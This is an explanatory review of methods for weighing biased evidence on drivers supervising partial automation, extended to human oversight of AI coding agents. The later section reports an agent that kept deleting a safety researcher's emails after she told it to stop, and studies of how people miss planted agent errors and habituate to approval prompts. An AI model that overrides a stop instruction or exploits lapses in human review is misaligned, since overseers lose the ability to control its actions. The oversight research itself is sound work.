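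Studies differ in how long their participants have used the system, which might be a 40-minute simulator session, a month with a borrowed car or three years of ownership. If a study of owners finds them less attentive than a study of beginners does, both may be right.

When the target quantities match, the next step is to check whether chance could explain the disagreement. It easily could if the difference between the two results is less than about twice √(*s*₁² + *s*₂²), where *s*₁ and *s*₂ are their standard errors.

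### Which way each bias pushes

ROBINS-I is a tool for judging studies that did not assign people at random. Reviewers using it compare each study with an imaginary randomised trial of the same question. *SGLT2 Inhibitors and the Risk of Infections in Type 2 Diabetes* used it to check each result for seven types of bias, including bias from confounding, participant selection, missing data and selective reporting. It rated the risk of each type as low, moderate, serious or critical, and used the worst of the seven ratings as the result's overall rating.

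For partial automation, the imaginary trial would randomize, for each trip, whether the driver could switch the system on. The Utah study came fairly close because its manual days were chosen at random. Most other naturalistic studies fall short on confounding because drivers chose when to use automation. Rating a study by its worst problem is harsh but sensible, since careful video coding can't correct for comparing an empty motorway with a busy one.

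Cochrane, an organisation that reviews medical evidence, teaches that risk of bias applies to individual results, not to a whole study (Cochrane, 2022). The 2019 paper, for example, is decent evidence about last-moment rescues but poor evidence about missed hazards. People who call the whole study good or bad are usually considering only one of the two.

GRADE, another medical system, rates a whole body of evidence on one outcome. *Impact of HPV vaccine on CIN2+ recurrence after conization* uses it and starts randomised trials at high certainty and observational studies at low. Reviewers then lower the rating for risk of bias, inconsistent results, indirect evidence, imprecision or signs of unpublished studies. They can raise it if the effect is large, if it grows with the dose, or if the remaining confounding would have made the effect look smaller. The last of these reasons applies to the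 interviews with Tesla enthusiasts, who had some motive to make themselves and the car look good but still described bad habits.

Neither system measures the size of a bias, and a rating of "serious" does not show whether the result is too high or too low. The same flaw can bias different outcomes in different directions. For example, drivers use automation mostly on easy roads, where people crash less but probably also eat and text more. This habit makes automation look safer than it is when studies compare crash rates, and more distracting than it is when they measure distraction.

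Sometimes we can estimate the size as well. Before Goodall adjusted for road type, Autopilot's crash rate was 0.57 times the manual rate, and afterwards it was 0.90 times. On a logarithmic scale, road choice had biased the comparison by about

ln(0.57) − ln(0.90) ≈ −0.46

With the other crash categories in the data he used, the bias could range from roughly +0.07 to −0.83. Giving that range, though it is wide, is much more useful than calling the bias "serious".

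Some reviewers instead score each study for quality and weight it by the score. Turner and colleagues reject this because a score doesn't show whether bias raised or lowered a study's result, and many items on a typical checklist may be unrelated to bias. Cochrane's *Risk of bias assessments* quotes the epidemiologist Greenland, who called such scoring perhaps "the most insidious form of subjectivity masquerading as objectivity".

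### When agreement counts for something

Lawlor and colleagues recommend triangulation, which means comparing results from approaches whose main biases are unrelated. If the results agree, a shared mistake is an unlikely explanation. Agreement is most convincing when the biases would push the results in opposite directions. The approaches must address the same question, and reviewers should state the expected direction of each bias where they can.

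Approaches that look different can share a bias. Lawlor and colleagues give the example of a trial of statins, which lower cholesterol, and a genetic study of people whose genes act on the same biological pathway. If statins also affect the heart in a way unrelated to cholesterol, both studies will overestimate cholesterol's effect. Analysing one dataset with several statistical methods doesn't count as triangulation either, because every analysis uses the same faulty measurements.

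Much of the driving evidence has this problem, because so much of it comes from the MIT programme. A little arithmetic shows how much that costs. Suppose one naturalistic study has a standard error of 0.35, and its bias could plausibly be off by 0.3 in either direction. Its total uncertainty is √(0.35² + 0.3²), or 0.46. Adding four more studies of the same size with exactly the same bias brings this down to

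√(0.35²/5 + 0.3²) ≈ 0.34

Adding one study of a different kind, no better than the first but with an unrelated bias, would bring it down to 0.33. That is slightly lower than four repeats would bring it, and no number of repeats could bring it below 0.3. Cochrane's handbook likewise tells reviewers to draw weaker conclusions from consistent studies if all of them may be flawed.

Many naturalistic studies support the claim that partial automation causes drivers to do more things other than driving, but nearly all of them share one bias, which is that drivers chose when to use the automation. The Utah study removed this bias and found no significant difference, so comparing studies with different biases weakens the claim.

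Combining different kinds of studies strengthens the claim that drivers sometimes fail to step in when the automation needs them to. On Volvo's test track, some drivers may have let the car hit the obstacle because it was soft. In the simulator comparison of automated and manual driving, nobody was in danger in either condition, so the lack of danger can't easily explain why only the automated drivers acted late. Crash investigators see only failures, but the danger in those cases was real. Since these three methods have little in common and drivers acted late or not at all in each, we can be confident that this happens, though the evidence doesn't establish how often.

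Cicchino's check on slow roads is what Lawlor and colleagues call a negative control, a test for an effect where there should be almost none.

*A guide for planning triangulation studies to investigate complex causal questions* recommends that researchers choose approaches with different biases before they collect any data. Nobody planned the driving research this way. Anyone who triangulates it now already knows the results and will be tempted to find larger biases in the studies they dislike.

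### A worked example with invented numbers

Triangulation gives a qualitative conclusion. If we want a numerical estimate, we can use Turner and colleagues' method, which adds an allowance for bias to ordinary pooling.

The studies in this example are invented. Each estimates the log odds ratio of distraction with automation on compared with off. If drivers are distracted 10 percent of the time with automation off and 20 percent of the time with it on, the odds of distraction rise from 1 to 9 to 1 to 4. The odds ratio is 2.25, and its natural logarithm is about 0.8. A log odds ratio of zero means no difference, and a negative value means less distraction with automation.

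| Invented study | Log odds ratio | Standard error | Weight in plain pooling | Bias uncertainty | Weight after allowing for bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naturalistic | 0.8 | 0.35 | 2% | 0.3 | 50% |
| Laboratory | 1.0 | 0.20 | 6% | 0.7 | 20% |
| Company | −0.3 | 0.05 | 92% | 0.6 | 30% |

The company's and the laboratory's results differ by 1.3. That is more than six times the standard error of the difference, so chance is not a plausible explanation for the conflict.

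Plain pooling weights each study by 1/*s*², where *s* is its standard error. The company's study has so much data that it gets 92 percent of the weight, and the pooled value is −0.20, with a 95 percent interval from −0.30 to −0.11. A reader would conclude with great confidence that automation reduces distraction, even though two of the three studies found that it more than doubles the odds of distraction.

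To allow for bias, we subtract the expected bias *μ* from each estimate *y*, and add the uncertainty about that bias, *b*, to the study's error:

weight = 1/(*s*² + *b*²)

pooled value = Σ weight × (*y* − *μ*) / Σ weight

Assessors set *b* and *μ* by judgement. Turner and colleagues have each assessor ask what apparent effect a bias might produce if there were no real effect. The assessor then marks a range that seems twice as likely to contain the answer as to miss it. The middle of the range becomes *μ*, and half its width becomes *b*.

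Suppose an assessor finds three problems with the company study:

| Problem | Expected bias | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| It counts only the distraction that the car's sensors notice | −0.3 | 0.4 |
| Trained staff used the automation, while ordinary owners drove by hand | −0.2 | 0.4 |
| Drivers saved the automation for easy roads | +0.1 | 0.2 |
| Total | −0.4 | 0.6 |

The expected biases add up. If the problems are independent, their uncertainties combine as √(0.4² + 0.4² + 0.2²) = 0.6. The assessor therefore thinks that if automation made no difference, this study would probably have reported an odds ratio between 0.37 and 1.22.

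With the bias uncertainties from the table, and an expected bias of −0.4 for the company alone, the pooled value is 0.63, with a 95 percent interval from −0.01 to 1.27. Automation now appears to raise the odds of distraction by a factor of about 1.9, though anything from no effect to a factor of 3.6 fits the data.

The assumed bias of −0.4 contributed very little to this reversal. With an expected bias of zero for every study, the pooled value is still 0.52. Nearly all the change came from allowing that the company's figure could be wrong by more than its tiny standard error. Once *b* is 0.6, a company with a hundred times as much data would get almost the same weight.

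Turner and colleagues tried the method on eight studies of an injection that protects the later pregnancies of women with Rhesus-negative blood. Only one was a randomised trial. Allowing for bias moved the combined estimate by about 10 percent and nearly tripled its variance, but the evidence for the injection remained strong. The largest study lost the most information. After the first round of adjustments, it carried only about a quarter of what it had appeared to carry.

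### How to get the answer you want

The last step is to change the judgements, which also shows how someone could cheat. All these rows use the same three invented results:

| Judgement | Pooled value (95% interval) | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|
| No allowance for bias | −0.20 (−0.30 to −0.11) | 0.8 |
| Bias uncertainties as above, no expected bias | 0.52 (−0.13 to 1.16) | 1.7 |
| The same, with a company bias of −0.4 | 0.63 (−0.01 to 1.27) | 1.9 |
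| The same, with a naturalistic bias of +0.3 as well | 0.48 (−0.16 to 1.12) | 1.6 |
| A defender sets the company's uncertainty at 0.2 and expects no bias | −0.05 (−0.40 to 0.31) | 1.0 |
| A critic sets it at 3 and expects no bias | 0.84 (0.08 to 1.60) | 2.3 |

The main answer, in the third row, corrects only the company's study for a bias with a known direction. That choice is questionable because drivers' preference for easy roads probably exaggerates distraction in the naturalistic study. Correcting both studies lowers the answer to 0.48. An assessor who adjusts only the other side's studies can be unfair overall even if each adjustment looks reasonable.

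The critic's trick is harder to spot because it looks like modesty. By claiming to know almost nothing about the company's bias, the critic removes the company's study from the calculation and gets the only interval that lies entirely above zero. A very wide range can be legitimate. The assessors in *Dietary energy density and adiposity* could use one when a study of adults had no relevance to a question about children. But they had to judge the study's relevance, and a critic who already knows the results may be choosing the range based on those results instead.

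The full method gives some protection against the defender. Turner and colleagues add a third term to each study's variance, estimated from any disagreement that the biases don't explain. This term is large in the defender's case, and including it moves the pooled value from −0.05 to 0.36 and makes the interval far wider. It barely affects the other rows with an allowance for bias, including the critic's. If you assume a study could be wrong by almost any amount, no result would be surprising, so the calculation can't show that the assumption is mistaken.

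Most of the protection therefore has to come from how people choose the numbers. Turner and colleagues suggest judging a study's relevance without seeing its results, and they forbid assessors from basing the size of a bias on the effect a study found. For politically sensitive decisions, they want the interested parties to approve the assessors in advance and the completed checklists to be made public. In their example, the paper's four authors were the assessors, and their separate answers were close, with odds ratios from 0.25 to 0.31. Assessors chosen by Tesla and by IIHS would probably disagree much more. Turner and colleagues advise showing such answers separately instead of averaging them. That would at least show which judgement the two sides disagreed about.

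### Whether to discount a study for its funder

The best evidence on funding comes from medicine. Cochrane's *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (2017), a review led by Andreas Lundh, combined 75 papers that compared studies of drugs and medical devices by who had paid for them. Company-sponsored studies reported favourable results 1.27 times as often as other studies, so if 50 in 100 other studies reported favourable results, about 64 in 100 sponsored ones would. Sponsored studies reported favourable conclusions 1.34 times as often, and their conclusions matched their results less often.

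The reviewers found no sign that sponsored studies did worse on the usual checks, and sponsored studies did better on blinding. They concluded that the industry's bias must come from something those checks miss. That supports discounting studies according to who funded them, because nobody can correct for flaws that aren't visible in the paper.

But companies might also fund trials mainly of drugs that work. To account for this, Oostrom (2024), in *Funding of Clinical Trials and Reported Drug Efficacy*, compared trials that tested the same psychiatric drugs against the same alternatives but had different funders. For example, the antidepressant Effexor did better than Prozac in 12 of the 14 trials funded solely by Effexor's maker, Wyeth, and in one of the three trials with other funding. Across all the drugs, a drug looked 49 percent more effective when its maker had sponsored the trial.

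Oostrom found that most of this gap came from trials going unpublished. Firms were more likely to publish when their own drug did well, and the gap shrank once she added the missing results. It was also smaller for trials registered in advance. So published trials can badly mislead readers even if each one is sound.

Sterne (2013), in *Why the Cochrane risk of bias tool should not include funding source*, concluded that if negative studies are missing, marking down the published ones makes little sense. Reviewers should instead look for the missing studies and check what the company chose to compare its product with.

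His main example was Vioxx, a painkiller made by Merck. In a large trial that Merck paid for, patients on Vioxx had five times as many heart attacks as patients on naproxen, an older drug. The investigators suggested that naproxen protected the heart. Merck withdrew Vioxx four years after they published, when another trial confirmed the danger. Anyone who refused to read company-funded research would have missed the data that first revealed it. The investigators' mistake was in how they interpreted the data, and that interpretation depended on which drug Vioxx was compared with. Tesla's decision to compare its cars with the average American car deserves suspicion for the same reason, even if its crash counts are accurate.

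Some of Sterne's colleagues have since worked out a compromise. In *Development of a Tool for Addressing Conflicts of Interest in Trials (TACIT)*, Lundh, Boutron and colleagues have reviewers decide whether a trial raises "notable concern" about conflicts of interest, separately from its other flaws. The reviewers can then repeat their analysis without the trials that raise this concern and see whether the answer changes.

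For driving research, it seems best to correct for the flaws we can identify, then add some uncertainty if the company decided which results to publish. Carmakers don't have to register their analyses in advance, so readers can't tell how many went unpublished. That is a good reason to widen the range around Tesla's published figures. The range around Volvo's test-track result needs less widening because the result went against the company's interests. Nobody has measured a sponsorship effect for cars, so taking Oostrom's 49 percent off a carmaker's claim would be guesswork. We also shouldn't correct for the same problem twice, for example by adjusting for Tesla's use of trained drivers and then adjusting again because Tesla employed them.

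### Critics with motives and papers without peer review

The same rules should apply to critics. *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, a guide to reporting trials, counts both financial interests and personal allegiances as conflicts of interest. It stresses that a conflict is a risk of undue influence, not evidence of wrongdoing. By that standard, Niedermeyer had a conflict when he criticised the 2019 study.

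A critic's motive matters most when readers have to take the critic's word, and hardly matters when they can check the objection against the study's published method. A motivated critic is also likely to look only for errors that push the result in one direction. When such a critic finds a real flaw, we should correct for it and also look for flaws that push the result the other way.

A critic can be right about a flaw in a study and still get their own estimate wrong. Quality Control Systems gave good reason to discard the reported 40 percent fall in Tesla's crash rate, but not to adopt its own figure of a 59 percent rise.

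People who combine studies can have financial conflicts too. In *Financial conflicts of interest in systematic reviews*, Hansen, Lundh and colleagues (2019) could not establish whether such conflicts are linked to reviews' results, but they still suggest relying mainly on reviewers without them.

A lack of peer review should change our view of a paper mostly where the paper leaves out information. The 2019 study doesn't report how often the annotators first disagreed, and readers can't work that out, which is a reason to be less certain about the count of zero. The missing confidence interval is no reason to mark the paper down, because readers can calculate it.

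Peer review provides only modest reassurance, because referees seldom see the raw data. The researchers themselves found the coding errors in the first analysis of the Volvo drivers. When a study depends on people judging footage, having a second team code the same clips would be a much better check than having two referees read the manuscript.

### The driving evidence, kind by kind

This table applies the first three steps to each kind of evidence. The directions are judgements, and individual studies can differ from the rest of their kind.

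| Kind of evidence | Question it answers | Main bias | Direction of the bias | Best used for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded takeovers | When drivers take over in a tricky situation, are they in time? | Hazards that drivers missed usually leave no record | Makes drivers look more vigilant | Learning when drivers choose to take over |
| Recorded glances, hands and activities | Do drivers attend less with automation on? | Drivers choose easy roads for automation | Exaggerates the effect of automation | Describing ordinary habits and how they change |
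| Field trials with assigned manual days | Does automation itself cause the difference? | Small samples, and drivers who know they are being filmed | Unclear; may hide a moderate effect | Separating automation from the choice of road |
| Attention reminders | How do drivers respond to the car's monitoring? | The sensors measure a stand-in for attention | A low count flatters drivers; clips chosen around reminders do the opposite | Studying how drivers adapt to reminders |
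| Simulators | Do drivers miss hazards or respond late? | Hazards are too common, and nobody is in danger | Mixed for miss rates; smaller for comparisons with manual driving | Comparing automated and manual driving with the same hazards |
| Test tracks | Do drivers act when the car does not? | Crashing seems harmless, and the automation has seemed perfect | Probably exaggerates failures | Showing that a driver can watch the road and still not act |
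| Response times and brain activity on the road | Are drivers less alert? | Frequent prompts, and measures with more than one meaning | Probably hides brief lapses | Ruling out long spells of dozing |
| Surveys and interviews | What do drivers say they do? | Drivers report on themselves | Probably understates bad habits | Finding behaviour that cameras should look for |
| Police reports and insurance claims | Do cars with the system crash less? | Other safety equipment, different buyers, and no record of when the system was on | Better equipment and careful buyers flatter automation; low use hides any effect | Checking claims of a large benefit across all driving |
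| Official investigations | What went wrong in this crash? | Investigators see only crashes | Exaggerates how common inattention is | Proving that a particular kind of failure happens |
| Manufacturers' data | How often do crashes and warnings occur per mile? | The company chooses the comparison and what to publish | Usually flatters the product | Supplying mileage and counting rare events, if outsiders can check them |

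## Whether the driving evidence applies to people supervising AI software

AI agents are programs that use a language model to carry out tasks, such as editing files, running commands or sending emails. They make mistakes, and the usual safeguard is human supervision. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study of 86 working systems. Of these, 68 percent ran for at most ten steps before a person intervened, and 74 percent relied mainly on people to judge the results.

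Most of the evidence on supervising AI software concerns programmers, who supervise agents in two main ways. They can approve each action before the agent takes it, or they can let the agent work, interrupt it if something looks wrong, and check the result. The second way is closer to what a driver does with partial automation. The first has no equivalent in a car, which steers without waiting for the driver's approval.

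### How the two tasks differ

| Feature | Driver | Person supervising an AI agent | Do the driving findings apply? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to respond | Often a few seconds | No limit when approving; seconds or minutes when the agent works alone | Less for approvals, more when the agent works alone |
| Frequency of errors | Dangerous failures are very rare | Ordinary mistakes are common, disasters rare | More as agents become reliable |
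| Visibility of errors | Most hazards are plain to anyone who looks | Many stay hidden until someone runs the right check | Less, since looking is not enough |
| Undoing errors | Nobody can undo a crash | People can undo most actions, but not a sent email | Less, except for permanent actions |
| Systems per person | One | Often several | Less, since one car is probably easier to follow |
| Monitoring of the supervisor | Sensors and attention reminders | Usually none | Less for cameras, more for prompts that people learn to dismiss |

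*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) points out that an approval request pauses the agent until the person answers, so nobody has to decide in three seconds. People still hurry, though. In Yan's *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), one group approved or refused 18 actions by a simulated assistant and averaged about eight seconds per action. When the agent works alone, time can be short because, as in a car, the system keeps going while the person reacts. Yan describes an agent that began deleting a safety researcher's emails and continued after she told it to stop.

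Errors are also harder to see than in driving. A driver who looks up will notice a stopped lorry, but a programmer can read a command carefully without learning what it will do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of a request to run a setup script, which looks routine although the script could contain anything. Problems with user review contributed to the damage in 105 of the study's 290 reports of file damage. In 80 of these, users had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the request contained too little information. Like crash files, these reports can't be used to calculate a rate.

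People supervising AI software can often undo its mistakes, so noticing one late is much less serious than it is for a driver, who has to spot a hazard in time to avoid a crash. A programmer who finds a fault the next morning has often still supervised well enough. Anthropic, which makes the coding agent Claude Code, estimated in *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) that only 0.8 percent of the actions its customers' agents took were irreversible, though its own model made that estimate from limited context.

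Supervisors may also have more to follow. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026), 12 people ran three web tasks at once, and most said they wanted to do other things while the agent worked. Ten of 12 attempts at one task, comparing the price of aquarium passes, ended with a wrong answer. Agents have improved since, but that may make them harder to supervise, as NASA researchers found with dependable cockpit automation.

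Programmers can learn to click "approve" on requests and carry on, much as Tesla drivers learned to respond to attention reminders by nudging the wheel. Software practitioners interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described clicking through familiar requests and skipping review when they were short of time.

### When researchers plant the errors

Researchers can plant errors in software more easily and safely than they can stage hazards on a road. Several recent experiments therefore include a count of the errors people could have caught, which the 2019 Tesla study lacked.

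In Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), 1,053 paid testers did coding work, and a clearly dangerous command replaced one ordinary permission request. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gave 80 volunteers 12 requests each, half of which broke a rule the user had set. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) gave 36 people six programming tasks, and in two of them the agent wrote faulty code that passed the checks provided. Yan's participants, who worked outside the software industry, saw seven actions that went beyond the assistant's task.

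| Experiment | People | Planted errors | Share caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, dangerous command | 1,053 | 1,053 | 14% |
| Dissanayake and colleagues, hidden fault in code | 36 | 71 | 39% (found and fixed) |
| Hossain and colleagues, ordinary request | 20 | 120 | 45% |
| Hossain and colleagues, request with its history and consequence | 20 | 120 | 76% |
| Yan, approval of every action | 34 | 238 | 60% |

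The results vary too widely to support any general figure for how well people supervise AI, and some of the differences come from what was counted as an error. In Yan's experiment, 30 of 34 people let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight, while only seven let it announce publicly that they were travelling. Many of the 30 probably noticed that nobody had asked for the call and were glad of it. Excluding the call raises the share of errors caught from 60 to 68 percent.

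Anthropic's 14 percent is harder to dismiss, because the command was plainly dangerous. Each tester saw only one such command, so the results aren't clustered by tester, and the margin of error is about 2 percentage points. But the testers weren't working on their own projects and may not have cared what happened to the files. Anthropic also used the result to justify replacing manual approval with automatic checks, so it had an interest in finding that people performed poorly.

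The same test produced something like a vigilance decrement. Testers caught about 17 percent of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more requests. Each tester faced only one dangerous command, so the two rates come from different people. Anthropic doesn't report randomizing when the command appeared, so the late group could contain more people who click through requests quickly. Choosing that moment at random for each tester would rule this out.

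#### Too little attention or too little information

Hossain and colleagues' results suggest that people supervise poorly partly because they lack information. In one of their scenarios, a user allows an agent to send only summary totals to an auditor. The agent copies the raw invoices into a file and asks to send that file to the auditor. The recipient is allowed and the file name looks harmless, so even a very attentive person could approve the request.

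The researchers compared four displays, from an ordinary request to one that added the user's original rule, the agent's history and a statement of what the action would amount to. People using the fullest display approved fewer unsafe requests, but they also refused more harmless ones, 14 percent instead of 8. Signal detection theory can show whether they had simply become more cautious. If *z* converts a share into standard deviations on the bell curve, sensitivity is

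*d*′ = *z*(share of unsafe requests refused) − *z*(share of harmless requests refused)

For the ordinary request this gives *z*(0.45) − *z*(0.083) ≈ 1.3, and for the fullest display *z*(0.76) − *z*(0.14) ≈ 1.8. People became more cautious, but they also got better at telling the two kinds of request apart. These figures are rough because they pool the decisions of 20 people per display.

Most of the improvement came from showing people more facts. People approved 32.5 percent of unsafe requests with a plain log and 24.2 percent with the fullest display, which contained the same facts, and the difference could be due to chance. Reading the extra facts raised the median decision time from 16 seconds to 33, which adds nearly half an hour a day for someone who answers 100 requests.

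An attention reminder can't supply missing information, so this part of the problem has little to do with drivers looking away. It more closely resembles what happened on Volvo's test track, where some drivers watched the obstacle and still hit it. Dissanayake and colleagues found something similar in software work. In 65 of 71 cases with a hidden fault, people did some checking beyond the compulsory test, but in 23 of these the checking was generic, such as rerunning the example provided. In five other cases, they produced evidence of the fault but didn't recognise it. In 34 of the 43 cases where they missed the fault, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5.

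Eye tracking did not reliably distinguish people who found a fault from those who missed it, but the time they took did. Those who found it took 10.8 minutes on average, compared with 5.8 for those who missed it, and spent a larger share of that time not typing, perhaps because they were reading or thinking. A camera that checks whether a programmer is facing the screen would therefore be a poor way to measure supervision, probably worse than a similar camera is for drivers.

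Frequent users of agents didn't find more faults than other participants either, but people who knew the programming language better did. The share of faults fixed rose from 28 to 51 percent after participants saw how their first three solutions had done. Practice with the tasks may explain some of that rise, but feedback is also a plausible cause. Drivers seldom get such feedback, because they don't learn that they missed a hazard when the car handles it.

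These percentages also depend on which faults the researchers planted. People fixed 8 percent of one and 75 percent of another.

### Whether a human supervisor improves the result

A supervisor who misses most errors could still be worth having. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, updated their own 2024 meta-analysis of people working with AI. They measured each difference in standard deviations of performance:

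| Comparison | 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| People with AI, against people alone | +0.64 | +0.53 |
| People with AI, against the better of the two alone | −0.23 | −0.35 |

The two analyses share almost no studies, and the newer one covers only generative AI, so their agreement is fairly impressive. But the negative figure is based on only 171 of the newer analysis's 1,955 results, those from experiments that also tested the AI alone.

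How well a person and an AI perform together seems to depend heavily on which of them is stronger. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) reports from the 2024 analysis that combinations of the two beat the better partner by 0.46 when the person was stronger, and fell short by 0.54 when the AI was stronger. On that evidence, people may increasingly make results worse as AI improves, by overruling correct answers. *Confirmation bias* (2025) adds that the losses came in decisions, while people and AI creating content together did better than either alone.

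Most of these experiments, though, tested collaboration rather than supervision, and measured average performance. A supervisor who spoils a few good answers might still be worth having if they stop the AI from deleting a company's database once. The same problem arises in road safety, where a driver's occasional intervention matters far more than its effect on the average mile suggests.

### Experienced users approve more and interrupt more

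Usage records come from real work and cover far more people than any experiment. In Anthropic's autonomy study, people new to Claude Code let it act without asking in about 20 percent of sessions, while people who had used it for around 750 sessions did so in over 40 percent. Interruptions also rose with experience, from 5 percent of turns to about 9 percent. A turn is the work the agent does between the user's instruction and its next stop.

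Experienced users approve fewer individual steps but interrupt the agent more often, which Anthropic interprets as a change of strategy toward intervening when it matters. That may be right, but the same pattern could appear if users had become careless about approvals and were interrupting more because they were giving the agent harder work. Anthropic acknowledges that harder work could explain the rise in interruptions.

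The people at the two ends of the curve may also differ. Anthropic included only accounts opened after 19 September 2025 and published in February, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions had averaged about five a day. These heavy users may have trusted the agent more from the start. Virginia Tech's comparison of owners with beginners had the same weakness.

Turns are also a questionable measure of exposure. In Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), each instruction from a novice led to about five actions, and each one from an expert led to about 12. That study rated people's skill at the task, not their time with the product. But if turns differed as much between new and experienced users, new users would have interrupted 1 time per 100 actions and experienced users 0.75 times, and the apparent increase in vigilance would be a decrease.

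Many interruptions have nothing to do with catching errors. Anthropic classified 32 percent as supplying missing context or corrections, and 17 percent as responses to an agent that was slow, stuck or doing too much. More importantly, an error that nobody notices causes no interruption, just as a hazard that a Tesla driver missed usually caused no takeover. Here are invented figures for 1,000 turns:

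| Users | Turns with a serious error | Interruptions | Errors caught | Share caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New | 60 | 50 | 40 | 67% |
| Experienced, if supervising skilfully | 100 | 90 | 80 | 80% |
| Experienced, if attention has declined | 300 | 90 | 80 | 27% |

Anthropic's records would show the same 9 percent in the last two rows.

Approval rates are just as ambiguous. Claude Code users approve 97 percent of permission requests, which Anthropic takes as a sign that many are clicking by reflex. But perfect supervisors would also approve 97 percent if 3 percent of requests deserved refusal. Users reject 39 percent of the plans the agent proposes, so they evidently read some of what it shows them. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar split among 203 developers. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61 percent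 said they often approved at least one type of action without a close look. They might be saving their attention for what matters, or forgetting that a command can do damage that never appears in the code.

Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, tried to distinguish the two readings using 11,429 reviews of agents' code by 400 people. The approval rate rose from 30.1 percent in the earlier half of each person's reviews to 36.8 percent in the later half. Comments per review fell by 22 percent from the first tenth of each person's reviews to the last tenth. Approvals of human-written code in the same projects fell over the period, so the reviewers hadn't become more lenient in general.

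Reviewers can reasonably inspect code less closely as it improves, because better code gives them less to comment on and it makes sense to check a reliable contributor less. This undercuts Yu and colleagues' case for habituation, which assumes that reviewers whose trust was justified would have kept inspecting as closely as before. Their one good argument against improving code as the cause is that approvals tracked each reviewer's experience more closely than the date. But they didn't measure code quality, and they accept that rising approval would be rational if the code had improved.

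Even a count of errors isn't enough if it includes only the errors somebody caught. In *Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation* (2026), a person working with a team of agents detected 12, 12 and 26 percent of the agents' errors in three experiments. The agents caught many of the others themselves, so the person didn't necessarily miss them. The tally also seems to be based on corrections, so it would leave out any error the whole team overlooked.

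To distinguish skilled supervision from declining attention, researchers need to know what share of serious errors users catch before those errors do harm. Independent reviewers could check a random sample of finished work, including sessions with no interruptions, and record which errors the user caught in time, caught too late or missed. They would then follow the same users as they gained experience, comparing tasks of similar difficulty. If users more often let the agent act without asking, a steady or rising share of errors caught would suggest skilled supervision, while a falling share would suggest declining attention. That decline might still be a reasonable trade if the extra missed errors were easy to undo.

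## What a credible replication would need

Repeating the 2019 MIT study exactly would show very little about whether drivers miss hazards, because there would again be no record of hazards that the driver missed but the car handled. Testing the original grading would not require new driving, since a second team could grade the same 18,928 takeovers and report how often it agreed with the first.

Takeovers are also a poor sample of hazards because people take over for many other reasons. *Why do drivers and automation disengage the automation?* (Nordhoff and De Winter, 2023) reports that Tesla users took over when they were in a hurry, wanted to enjoy driving, had an uneasy passenger or felt embarrassed by the car's behaviour. In *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving*, Wang and Zhou (2026) collected 16,446 takeovers by 364 drivers, but only 6,206 were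 left after reviewers removed turns, lane changes, stops at lights and unclear cases.

A replication should test the broader claim that people drew from the 2019 paper, that drivers supervise partial automation well. It could measure whether, on the same roads, ordinary drivers miss a larger share of hazards when they can use partial automation than when they drive by hand.

### Listing the hazards before looking at the driver

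One group of annotators would see only forward video and map data, and would list every hazard and the moment it became visible. Other annotators would then check what the driver did at each one. Because the list would already exist, a hazard that the driver missed would count as much as one that led to a takeover.

The annotators should define hazards by what is on the road, such as a stopped vehicle in the lane, and not by how close the car came to it. A driver who notices a stopped lorry early and changes lanes never gets near it, so a list of close calls would leave that driver out and make supervision look worse than it is.

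Researchers also can't rely on the car's own sensors to identify hazards. Wang and Zhou reviewed 749 safety-critical takeovers and found 323 in which the car was closing rapidly on a vehicle ahead. In 97 of those, the vehicle was clearly visible in the video, but the logged data showed it late, didn't match the video or omitted it. A list built from the logs would leave out many of the hazards for which a driver matters most.

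The study then needs a definition of a miss. A driver who sees a hazard and rightly leaves the automation on does nothing that a log would record, so the test has to be whether the driver looked in time. A car travelling at 60 miles an hour (26.8 metres a second) and braking firmly, at 5 metres per second squared, must start to brake

*v*/(2*a*) = 26.8/10 ≈ 2.7 seconds

before it would reach a stationary object. If we allow 1.5 seconds to react, the driver has to have looked at the object at least 4.2 seconds before reaching it. Anyone who hasn't looked by then has missed it.

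Drivers in Volvo's test-track experiment hit an obstacle even when they were looking, so each participant should finish with one track session that includes a soft obstacle the automation doesn't react to. Researchers can surprise each driver only once, so they would randomly assign half the drivers to meet the obstacle with automation on and half to meet it while driving by hand. If 28 percent hit the obstacle with automation on, as in Volvo's experiment, and 10 percent hit it while driving by hand, about 71 drivers per group would give an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. If 15 percent hit it while driving by hand, researchers would need about 153 drivers per group for the same chance.

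### Who takes part, and when they can automate

Commuters are the best participants because they drive the same route at about the same time each day. Researchers could pair two Tuesdays and toss a coin to decide on which one the commuter drives manually. The Utah study also assigned manual days at random, but only one a week.

On automation days, drivers should be free to switch the system off. Someone who does so before a difficult junction is supervising well, and defenders of the 2019 paper would rightly object to an analysis that gave no credit for it. The main comparison should therefore include every hazard on an automation day, whether or not the system was on. Researchers could also analyse only the hazards that occurred with the system on, but randomisation would not make that comparison fair, because drivers chose when to use the system.

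Half the participants should be owners with at least a year's experience and half should be new users, and the researchers should follow both groups for six months or more. They could invite people at random from vehicle registrations and publish the number who refused, which would answer the complaint in The Drive about recruiting on fan forums. New users should get only the instruction a dealer normally gives. Few buyers get as much as the 14 drivers studied by Mueller and colleagues, who had half an hour of instruction in a parked car and then an hour of training on the road.

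Software updates complicate any long study. During Mueller's study, the cars ran 12 software versions. Updates can change how drivers behave as well as how the car does. According to Nordhoff and De Winter, some users briefly test the limits of a new release, while others stop using the system for a while because of bugs.

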